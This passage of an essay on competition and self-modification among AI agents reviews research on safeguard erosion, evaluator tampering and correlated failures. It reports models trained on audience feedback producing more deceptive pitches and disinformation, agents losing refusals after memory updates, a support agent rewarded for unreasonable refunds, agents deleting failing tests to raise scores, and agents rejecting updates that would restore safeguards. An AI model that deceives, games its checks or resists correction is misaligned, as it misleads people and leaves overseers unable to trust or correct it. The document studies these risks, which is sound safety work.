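| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 54.2%, 54.9% |
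| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) | 52.4%, 53.0% |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) | 54.2%, 54.9% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) | 55.4%, 57.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) | 52.8%, 52.4% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) | 55.4%, 57.5% |
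| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) | 52.8%, 52.4% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In one of them, a pitch for a watch case described the case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five extra pitches in 1,024, and its 188.6% rise in disinformation amounts to about 32 extra posts.

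The paper's abstract pairs gains with harms from different training runs, which makes the tradeoff look simpler than it was. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism came from a run in which Qwen gained 2.4 points.

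The clearest exception is Llama's social media posts, which won more often after training and contained less disinformation, so audiences do not always reward falsehood. The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, the models' win rates improved at least as much on average in most markets. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

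Human readers confirmed part of the result. They preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation. El and Zou also checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 messages by hand. GPT-4o did well on most problems but missed four of the ten cases of unsafe encouragement they found.

This simulation is evidence about the selection term of the Price equation. A model wrote variants, an audience picked one, and training passed on the chosen variant's features. The experiment reproduced little of the rivalry between companies, because each model competed against its own drafts for a single pass through the data and no opponent retrained in response. Repeated rounds against adapting rivals might make the harm larger or smaller.

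### Safeguards that fade without a rival

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that had no rivals. In its most striking experiment, a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its weights did not change, but with these strategies in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

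The strategies were about fixing bugs, and nothing in the task rewarded the agent for dropping its refusals. The loss therefore belongs mostly to the second term of the Price equation, as a side effect of the update. Part of it may come from having any long block of coding advice in the prompt, regardless of content, but an owner who installed the memory would lose the refusals either way.

Every model that Shao and colleagues retrained on tasks it had generated for itself also became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual in two models they followed for 200 training steps. In agents that used memory, it could be abrupt. One customer service agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. This part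 of the study used only ten test questions at each checkpoint, so the timing is approximate.

Selection was more directly involved when the program AFlow searched for the best way to organise a coding agent's work. After 20 rounds, the winning design wrote three solutions and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer and refusals contain little detail. If each draft had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. Drafts for the same request are unlikely to be independent, but 4.8% is close to the observed 5.6%, which suggests that one compliant draft was usually enough to produce a compliant final answer.

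Agents also adopted dangerous tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. The experiment did not compare agents with their earlier versions, so it shows a failure to check rather than the loss of an earlier safeguard.

Simple remedies only partly reversed the damage. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's score for safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. A warning in the prompt raised the refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%. Later research has begun to examine more specific ways that safeguards fail. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, a benchmark that links false memories of having permission to unauthorised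 actions.

### Agents that protect their own goals

An agent that plans ahead might resist such losses. If it wants to avoid deleting people's files, it can predict that it would delete more of them after an update that removed this aim, so it has a reason to reject the update. On this view, an agent clever enough to rewrite itself would also be clever enough to keep its safeguards.

The reply works only if three things are true. The agent must hold the safeguard as a goal, but many safeguards are only habits that training instilled. It must also foresee what an update will do, which was hard in Shao and colleagues' experiments because the harmful updates looked like ordinary advice about bugs. Finally, it must control which updates go into use, and it lacks that control when a developer installs whichever version scores best.

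Even perfect goal preservation would only prevent losses during copying. In the company with 100 agents, the cautious ones could pass on their caution flawlessly every night and still fall to 5% of the fleet, because they finish fewer jobs. Their share may fall faster if inspecting their own updates takes time. Goal preservation would stop the decline only if it also kept reckless variants from arising or spreading.

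It can also protect the wrong goals, because an agent that has already lost a safeguard would have the same reason to reject an update that restores it. A safer approach is to test every update against earlier behaviour without relying on the agent's preferences. Gong and colleagues describe an early design, PowerPlay, that did this for skills by adding new problems while preserving the solutions to old ones. Developers could preserve refusals in the same way.

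### When the agent can change its evaluator

Testing an agent's updates is much less useful if the agent can edit the tests. Suppose a coding agent's score is the share of its tests that pass. If it deletes a test it fails, the score rises immediately and stays higher for every later version. Fixing the code takes more work and may raise the score less. Once the updater proposes such a deletion, selection will favour it, and the rising score will look like progress to the owner.

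A fixed evaluator with a blind spot is also dangerous, because it lets the same kind of unsafe update through each time. But the blind spot stays the same, so somebody who finds it can fix it. Gong and colleagues compare an agent that saves an unsafe repair skill with one that changes the rule for admitting skills. The saved skill affects the jobs that use it, while the changed rule affects every skill the agent considers afterwards.

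*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent can redesign the part of the system that contains a safety check, the check generally stops being a fixed limit and becomes one more thing to optimise. The argument is theoretical, and most current agents do not rewrite the procedures used to evaluate them. But it gives developers a good reason to keep those procedures out of the agent's reach as self-modification spreads.

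### Whether buyers can select for reliability

Customers also evaluate products, and they often want safe ones. Internet Explorer, Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, lost its users partly because of its reputation for being unstable and insecure, and rival browsers gained by being better. If buyers of AI agents behave the same way, safeguards may bring in more business than they cost.

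For this to work, the harm must be traceable and fall on the buyers. An owner will soon stop using an agent that deletes their files. The example of the silicone watch case is harder to judge, because the audience saw only the pitch and had no product to inspect. Real customers might return the case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabrications. Buyers have less reason to object when the harm falls on strangers, for example when an agent wins customers for its owner by spreading false news.

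Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine how much buyers must know about machines' software to stop machines that copy themselves too much from taking over. In their economic model, machines produce both consumer goods and copies of themselves. A machine with software of type $h$ uses its first $h$ units of output to make copies and the rest to make goods. In an efficient economy $h = 1$, so each machine replaces itself and people get everything else. A copying error then creates a few rogue machines with a slightly higher $h$. If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can keep these machines from spreading, because they become worthless and firms give them less electricity to make copies. If buyers know nothing about the software, the rogue machines receive as much electricity as the others and take over.

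The interesting case is in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most $a$ in either direction. An efficient machine never shows a reading above $1 + a$, so buyers can safely scrap any machine that does. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the error is no larger than $x$. A rogue machine then multiplies in each generation by at least

$$h\,G(1 + a - h)$$

For example, let $a = 0.1$ and suppose errors fall steadily to zero at that limit. A rogue machine that makes 5% too many copies is detected 12.5% of the time, so its kind shrinks by about 8% per generation. One that makes only 1% too many is detected 0.5% of the time, so its kind grows by about 0.5% per generation and doubles in about 140 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that, under their assumptions, some small deviation always escapes detection often enough to spread, however accurate the signal. In the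 only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The result depends on how likely errors are near their maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1% too many copies would be detected 5% of the time, and the number of such machines would shrink by 4% per generation. Scrapping suspicious machines would then keep the rogues out. The model also assumes that people cannot edit the software, but the owner of a coding agent can restore last week's version. The complete loss of consumption is therefore a poor forecast for today's agents. The model is more useful for showing that small losses can accumulate over many updates when buyers punish large lapses but miss small ones.

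### What independent evaluators can achieve

Independent testing can change which traits selection favors. Suppose an outside tester examines every agent in the 100-agent company before the nightly copying and removes some of the reckless ones. Cautious agents keep their share if the tester catches 5% of the reckless agents, and gain if it catches more. So a safeguard can survive a fairly weak test if the chance of getting caught is larger than the advantage of dropping the safeguard.

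That chance may not last. If the tester catches 10% of reckless agents because they share one visible flaw, those agents disappear and the remaining 90% pass every later test. The share of cautious agents then starts falling again. The tester therefore has to keep some tests secret, add new ones, and remain outside the agents' control.

New tests make it harder to tell whether an agent has changed or the standard has. Gong and colleagues propose measuring each update with a fixed reference evaluator $J^{\star}$ in a fixed environment $E^{\star}$. For a risk $j$, the change is

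$$\Delta r_{j,t}^{\star} = r_j(S_{t+1}; J^{\star}, E^{\star}) - r_j(S_t; J^{\star}, E^{\star})$$

A positive result means the measured risk rose. Overlapping versions of the evaluator let testers add new questions without losing the comparison. Gong and colleagues propose this method but do not measure how much harm it would prevent.

A limit outside the model can work even when nobody expects it to. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task because of its political content. They report no comparable limit on training for sales or social media engagement. Outside testing has to cover rival companies, or customers may move to an untested competitor whose agents finish more jobs.

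## Why rival agents can share the same weaknesses

When agents lose safeguards, each becomes more likely to fail. Competition can still protect customers, but only if the competing agents do not all fail at the same time. If one delivery firm's routing agent breaks down, for example, its customers can turn to nine competitors whose agents still work.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose there are $N$ agents, each of which fails in a given week with probability $p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the failures of any two. It is 0 if the agents are independent and 1 if they always fail together. On average a share $p$ of the agents fails, whatever the value of $r$. But the share varies from week to week, and its variance depends on both the individual agents and the pairs:

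$$\mathrm{Var} = p(1-p)\left[\frac{1-r}{N} + r\right]$$

Adding agents shrinks the term $(1-r)/N$ towards zero. It doesn't change $r$, because each new agent is as correlated with the existing agents as they are with each other.

In an invented example, two fleets each have 100 agents, and every agent has a 1% chance of failing in any week. Agents in the first fleet fail independently. In the second, half of each agent's risk comes from a fault that stops all 100 at once, such as a bug in a model they all use.

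| | Independent agents | Agents with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per week | 1 | 1 |
| Average in weeks when the shared fault does not strike | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the failed share | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Standard deviation with 1,000 agents | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| Chance that at least half fail in one week | about $6 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.5%, or once in 200 weeks |

The fleet with the shared fault has a 77% chance of going a year without the fault striking. During such a year, it will look about twice as reliable as the independent fleet.

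The formula also gives an effective number of agents, which is how many independent agents would vary as much as the actual fleet:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

The shared fault makes the correlation $r$ between agents about 0.5, so 100 agents vary about as much as two independent ones. Adding more agents cannot raise the equivalent number of independent agents above $1/r$, or about two.

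The correlation does not determine how bad the worst week is. If all the risk came from faults that each struck a random half of the fleet, the correlation would again be about 0.5. Half the agents would fail together once in 50 weeks, but all 100 would practically never do so. Judging the danger requires knowing how often all the agents fail together, as well as how correlated an average pair is.

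Rivals can become correlated because they build on the same components, because they copy whatever wins, or because they arrive at similar solutions independently.

### Common components

Companies that compete for the same customers may still rent the same model, install the same software packages and use the same cloud services. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that agents built on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses) could share vulnerabilities and failure modes. Self-modification does not remove this dependence. Two agents that have rewritten their notes and tools in very different ways may still call the same model at every step.

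Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate how much of this risk remains in a very large fleet. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, and the paper is preliminary. They write the harm that agent $k$ does in one episode as

$$L_k = a_k M B + \xi_k$$

Here $B$ is 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability $p_{\mathrm{sys}}$, and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the size of the shock, and $a_k$ is the agent's exposure to it, which averages 1 across the fleet. The agent's own harm $\xi_k$ averages $\mu$ and is independent of the shock and of the other agents. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst $1-\tau$ of episodes. As the fleet grows, the agents' own harms average out, and the expected shortfall of the fleet's average harm approaches

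$$\frac{M p_{\mathrm{sys}}}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

provided that the shock is no more common than the worst episodes, so that $p_{\mathrm{sys}} \le 1-\tau$. This is the common-exposure floor. In their illustration, $M = 1$, $\mu = 0.15$, the shock has a 3% chance, and the worst 5% of episodes count. The shock then accounts for three of the five worst episodes in every hundred, so the average harm in those five is $0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75$. Over all episodes the average is only 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, so even a fleet of that size had no protection against the shock.

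Nagaraj and Lee's theorem assumes a shock, but they do not show that deployed agents face one, and their numbers are illustrative. They say that estimating the real numbers is largely unsolved, because a fleet may have had only one fleet-wide event in its history, or none. The floor is still a good reason not to treat a large number of agents as a safety margin until somebody has checked what they have in common.

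A second theorem shows that catching an error afterwards does not lower the floor for irreversible harm, such as the deletion of a production database. Removing the agents' ability to do the damage lowers it, as does exposing fewer agents to the shock. The illustrative floor is 0.304 with all agents exposed, and the same formula gives about 0.04 if a new model version goes to only a tenth of the fleet. A staged release therefore limits the damage while it is under way, but it removes the danger only if the fault appears before the remaining agents get the update, and Knight Capital's fault did not appear in time.

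### Copying whatever wins

Competition can also make agents alike when they start out different. In the company that copied its most productive agents every night, any hidden fault in those agents would have spread along with their recklessness. Rival companies do something similar when they all buy the best product on the market.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that buying from the same supplier can leave every buyer worse off, even if the shared product never fails. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants with its own staff or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

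A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. One applicant is outstanding and worth 1 to whichever firm hires her, and the others are worth nothing extra. The algorithm puts her at the top of its list 80% of the time and otherwise at the bottom. Each firm's staff put her at the top 60% of the time, independently of everyone else. A firm's expected gain is:

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
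|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its staff** | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and get 0.40 each, less than the 0.42 each would have got if both had used their own staff. If the algorithm misses the outstanding applicant, it misses her for both firms, whereas a second, independent evaluation would have found her 60% of the time. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but it arises even if neither firm cuts corners.

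The general theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the top applicant, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though their combined hires would be better if both relied on staff.

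The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the staff. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own staff, because it does better with an independent list than with a copy of its rival's. As the algorithm improves, this preference weakens until the firm does equally well with either. But a rival that uses the algorithm takes better applicants than one that relies on staff, so both firms would do better if neither used it. If the algorithm is then made slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off than if both had relied on staff.

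In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that selfish choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They describe monoculture, the reliance of many parties on one source, as "not that bad". In the invented example, the firms do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its staff, and they then find the outstanding applicant 92% of the time. When both use the algorithm, they find her 80% of the time, or 13% less often.

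This is reassuring about ordinary operation, but much less so about systemic failure. The proof assumes that advice puts any two candidates in the right order more often than the wrong one. If the advice is biased enough, the loss can be arbitrarily large, and a fault in a shared model may be such a bias. The bound also applies only to average output. A fleet that stops completely for one week in 200 loses only 0.5% of its average output, which is well within the bound, but a pharmacy that needs a delivery that week won't get it.

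### Different developers, similar mistakes

Buying models from different developers may not prevent shared weaknesses, because those models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

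Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models also did, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, and a customer who bought both as a precaution would have had no way of knowing how alike they were.

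Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models will pick the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers attract models in general. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models to estimate, for each pair, how strongly a question draws wrong answers to the same option. It counts only the agreement beyond that estimate. As its title indicates, estimated differences in how models produce their answers help predict which models will fail together.

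Other tests also found large correlations between models' errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and different models' errors had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula for the effective number, 30 such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. Among the most capable judges, the average error correlation between models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini.

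*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined the worst case, in which every model fails. The mean error correlation among 15 leading models was 0.464. A standard statistical model with one common factor and that correlation predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.11% of questions, or about half a question in a set of 480. All 15 were actually wrong on 16 questions. The gap remained when the pool contained only one model from each provider. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong at once, but a thirtyfold gap is a strong reason not to infer the worst case from an average correlation.

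In one study, however, the better models were more independent of each other. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses strayed on 62 tasks. The average correlation across eight models was 0.90, but it was only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two that strayed least.

The highest figure for forecasting, an average error correlation of 0.77, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This figure may overstate how alike the models are. Each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, so forecasters who merely know little will also have correlated errors. If two people answer about 50% to every question, each with independent random variation of ten percentage points, and half the outcomes are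 yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 simply because neither knows the outcomes. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback or a common architecture could explain the models' similarity, but notes that the study cannot separate these causes.

All of these studies tested models on set questions. None observed self-modifying agents working for competing companies, and a wrong answer in a test is not the same as a breakdown. Shared mistakes matter most where a model's judgement is a safeguard, for example when rival agents all use models to approve their own updates. If one model fails to recognise an unsafe update, the others may miss it too.

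### Programs that grew alike

Facing the same opponents may also push rivals towards the same behaviour. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. The researchers carried out 96 separate runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrote programs to find one that would do well against the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers then scored each round's winner against 317 human-written warriors.

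The winners became more robust as the rounds went on, beating or tying with more of the human-written warriors. Winners from different runs also increasingly beat and lost to the same opponents. Their code stayed as varied as before, so comparing only the code would have missed the growing similarity in their weaknesses.

Kumar and colleagues call the convergence weak. It did not appear in every run, and they could see it only after pooling many runs. Their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some similarity comes with success, since two programs that beat every opponent have identical scores. The same language model wrote the new programs from the same instructions in all 96 runs, so its tendencies may explain part of the convergence.

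The experiment also differs from competition among self-modifying agents because an outside model rewrote the warriors between rounds, and old winners never changed in response to new ones. Rivals that all keep learning can fall into cycles instead. The results suggest that competition can produce shared weaknesses without shared code, but they provide little evidence about how quickly this would happen among companies.

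### Whether specialisation keeps agents different

Companies can also gain by differing from their rivals. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof assumes that a firm prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of its rival's. In the invented hiring example, suppose the algorithm finds the outstanding applicant 70% of the time instead of 80%. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm gets 0.39 from its own staff and only 0.35 from the algorithm, so it will keep using its own staff without any regulation. Copying the rival is better only if the algorithm's success rate is above 75%. A market is therefore most likely to converge when one product is clearly better than the others.

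In a separate Core War experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a different warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. On average, each of these specialists could beat or tie with only 27.9% of the human-written warriors, but 96.3% of those warriors lost to or tied with at least one specialist. A company whose agents serve one industry may similarly develop strengths that a general-purpose rival lacks.

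This variety helps customers only if somebody can switch to the right specialist in time. An agent trained to review contracts cannot take over parcel routing when the routing agents fail. Specialists may also share the component that breaks. For example, a legal agent and a trading agent may run on the same model. A useful backup can do the same job and is likely to fail for different reasons.

### Which differences help

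Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that had the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a model at random to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been 75% if all the firms had used one model, and 0.3% if they had ranked applicants randomly and independently. Mixing models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model causes, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent. Some of the remaining agreement may be justified, because some applicants do not fit the job.

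The choice of models matters more than the number of providers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an error correlation of 0.42 between capable judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between one of the most capable judges and an openly available model. By the formula for the effective number, adding a second capable judge is worth 0.41 of an independent one, while adding the open model is worth 0.87. However, the open models were less accurate, and the paper found that more independent evidence did not always give the most accurate majority vote. A weaker model that makes different errors might be more useful for alerting a person than for casting an equal vote.

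Human reviewers may add another kind of diversity. In Spiro's study, the crowd of human forecasters on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models. But greater accuracy does not make human reviewers independent of the models they check. Before ChatGPT's release, human biases across five topics closely resembled those of the models (a correlation of 0.87, just short of statistical significance), possibly because the models had learned from human writing.

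Using different models may not prevent agents from becoming harmful together if they watch one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet with no common components, in which each agent's harm increases by a fraction $\lambda$ of the average harm done by its peers. The fleet's average harm then settles at $\mu/(1-\lambda)$, where $\mu$ is the average harm without this peer influence. With $\mu = 0.15$, the fleet's average harm is 0.167 if $\lambda$ is 0.1 in normal times and 0.375 if $\lambda$ rises to 0.6 in a crisis. Every agent becomes more dangerous at the same time because its peers influence it more. If a crisis has a 3% chance, the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes is 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall.

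That result assumes that agents follow their peers more under stress, which no experiment has tested. Nagaraj and Lee describe an earlier herding experiment by Hansen and Lee that offers mixed evidence on agents in ordinary conditions. Language models relied on their own information more often than financial professionals had, but they began to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit. If agents do follow their peers more under stress, separating them into groups that face independent conditions will help, but changing the model will not. In the illustration, 16 such groups reduce the excess risk from about 0.12 to 0.02, though real markets can seldom be divided so cleanly.

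A buyer who wants a backup can test candidate agents for shared weaknesses most directly by giving them the same difficult cases and counting the cases that all of them fail. Different developers or different-looking code are poor evidence that agents will fail on different cases. If the agents modify themselves, the buyer also has to repeat the test after major updates, because two agents that once differed may since have adopted the same model, tool or winning strategy.

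## When agents adapt to one another too fast to settle

Agents can also fail together when none of them is faulty and every update makes sense. Each agent learns from what its rivals did last, but they are updating too, so it adapts to a situation that no longer exists. If all the agents correct the same error at once, they may overcorrect, and the next correction may have to be even larger.

### A market that overcorrects

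The simplest example is a Cournot market, named after the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot, in which firms choose how much to sell and the total determines the price. Suppose four firms sell computing time, and each firm's agent decides every night how many hours to offer the next day. (The numbers are invented.) The price of an hour is 100 minus the total number of hours on offer, and supplying an hour costs nothing. If its rivals offer $R$ hours between them, a firm that offers $q$ hours earns $q(100 - R - q)$, which is highest at

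$$q = \frac{100 - R}{2}$$

The market is in equilibrium when each firm offers 20 hours, at a price of 20. Suppose that one day all four offer 21. Each agent sees 63 hours from its rivals and cuts its own offer to 18.5. The next night, each agent sees only 55.5 hours from its rivals and raises its offer to 22.25. Each firm's deviation from equilibrium goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25. After four updates the firms offer more hours than customers would take for free, and after nine they offer nothing. From then on, days with no computing time for sale alternate with days on which the firms offer 200 hours, twice what customers would take for free.

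Every agent in this market chooses the best response to what its rivals did the day before, wrongly assuming that they will do the same again. Economists call this assumption naive expectations. Puu (2006), in *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem*, shows that it produces a two-period cycle in a market of this kind.

The market can settle if the agents move more cautiously. Let $n$ be the number of firms and $a$ the adjustment speed, the fraction of the way that each agent moves toward its best response in one round. If every firm is above equilibrium by $d$, each firm's best response is below equilibrium by $(n-1)d/2$. The next deviation is therefore

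$$(1-a)\,d - a\,\frac{n-1}{2}\,d = \left[1 - \frac{a(n+1)}{2}\right]d$$

The deviation shrinks only if the number in square brackets is between −1 and 1, which requires $a < 4/(n+1)$. At half speed, the four firms go from 21 hours to 19.75 and then to 20.06, and it soon dies out.

| Firms | What a deviation of 1 becomes after one full adjustment | Speed below which the market settles |
|---|---|---|
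| 2 | −0.5 | Settles even at full speed |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 0.36 |
| 100 | −49.5 | 0.04 |

The economist Theocharis published the result for full adjustment around 1960. According to Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012), McManus and Quandt corrected it almost immediately, and Puu notes that Palander had made the whole argument twenty years earlier.

Only errors in the same direction grow like this. If two of the four firms offer an hour too many and the other two an hour too few, the total is right, and full adjustment halves each firm's error. Rivals that depend on the same model are more likely to err in the same direction, so a weakness in that model can cause the initial errors that then grow.

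### Whether better forecasts would help

A capable agent would notice that the market alternates between empty and flooded days. If all four agents notice, then before an expected empty day each plans to sell 50 hours because it expects its rivals to offer nothing, and the market floods instead. Puu concludes that agents in such a market generally cannot learn any repeating pattern except a constant one, because acting on the pattern changes it.

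In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) doubt that agents able to predict the cycle would take over and calm the market. A single such agent would profit if its rivals did not predict the cycle, but forecasting takes resources, and the interaction between several competing forecasters easily becomes complicated too. In *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium*, Hommes, Ochea and Tuinstra (2011) model a market where information is costly. The market becomes chaotic as the number of firms increases, although the swings stay within limits.

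Varied decision rules and staggered investment are more promising than foresight for keeping markets stable. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that if firms use different decision rules, adding competitors may make a market stable under a wider range of conditions. In Puu and Panchuk's (2009) model, firms can change their capital only at intervals, and the market is stable if no more than two firms reinvest in the same period and wages are not too high.

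The four sellers of computing time can also benefit from taking turns, with each moving all the way to its best response. If each starts at 21 hours, the first seller moves to 18.5, the second to 19.75, the third to about 20.4 and the fourth to about 20.7. The total falls from 84 hours to 79.3, close to the equilibrium of 80. Each seller adjusts as sharply as before, but the later ones can see what the earlier ones have done.

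### When one agent chases another

The Cournot firms have a state in which none of them would gain by changing its output. Some contests have no such state unless the players act at random. Suppose a network has two entrances, and a defending agent can guard only one of them. An intruding agent does better at the unguarded entrance. Whatever the two do, one of them would gain by switching entrances, and once it switches, the other would gain by switching too.

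Pangallo and colleagues analyse learning in every type of game with two players and two moves. If the best responses form a cycle, as they do here, and the players learn quickly enough, they never settle. Their choices cycle endlessly or, in some cases, move chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting point grow until prediction fails. If one move is clearly better, or if both players gain by matching each other's choice, even fast learners settle. Two delivery agents that need a common address format will therefore find one, while the attacker and the defender may keep reacting to each other indefinitely.

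Players who react weakly to results also settle, but mainly because they choose almost at random. Pangallo and colleagues warn that the point where they settle may be far from any equilibrium. For example, a defender that guards each of two doors half the time is stable even if one door leads to the company's bank account and the other to nothing valuable.

### Learning in complicated games

Traders and software agents have far more than two moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied how often learning settles when two players each have 50 moves. They drew the payoffs at random, held them fixed, and let the players learn by a rule that economists had fitted to people's behaviour in experiments.

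Alice keeps a score $Q_i$, called an attraction, for each move $i$. After each round she updates all her scores:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is what Alice's move $i$ earns against Bob's move $j$, and $x_j$ is the probability that Bob plays $j$, so the sum is what move $i$ would have earned on average. Memory loss is measured by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ Alice remembers only the latest round, and at $\alpha = 0$ she gives every past round equal weight. She then plays move $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the scores influence her choice. Bob does the same.

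The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ matters most. Suppose one move steadily earns 0.1 more than another, and $\beta = 0.01$. The gap between their scores grows to $0.1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, Alice plays the better move only about 1.1 times as often as the other. With $\alpha = 0.001$ she plays it 2.7 times as often, and with $\alpha = 0.0001$ about 22,000 times as often. With a long memory (small $\alpha$), even a small advantage makes Alice almost certain to play the better move, which gives Bob a strong reason to change his own play.

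The third important number is $\Gamma$, the correlation between the players' payoffs. At $\Gamma = -1$, Alice wins whatever Bob loses; at 0, their payoffs are unrelated; and above 0, their interests partly agree. With a short memory, the players converge on a single fixed pair of strategies. With a long memory and partly opposed interests, they fall into cycles or chaos. With a long memory and shared interests, they settle on one of many such pairs, depending on where they started.

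In the most chaotic games, a player could be almost certain to choose a move for a while and later choose it with a probability as low as $10^{-72}$. Payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much like financial market prices. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method based on past data, because play varies in too many ways for patterns to repeat. They found the most complicated chaos when players' interests were moderately opposed, at a $\Gamma$ of about −0.6, but say they do not understand why.

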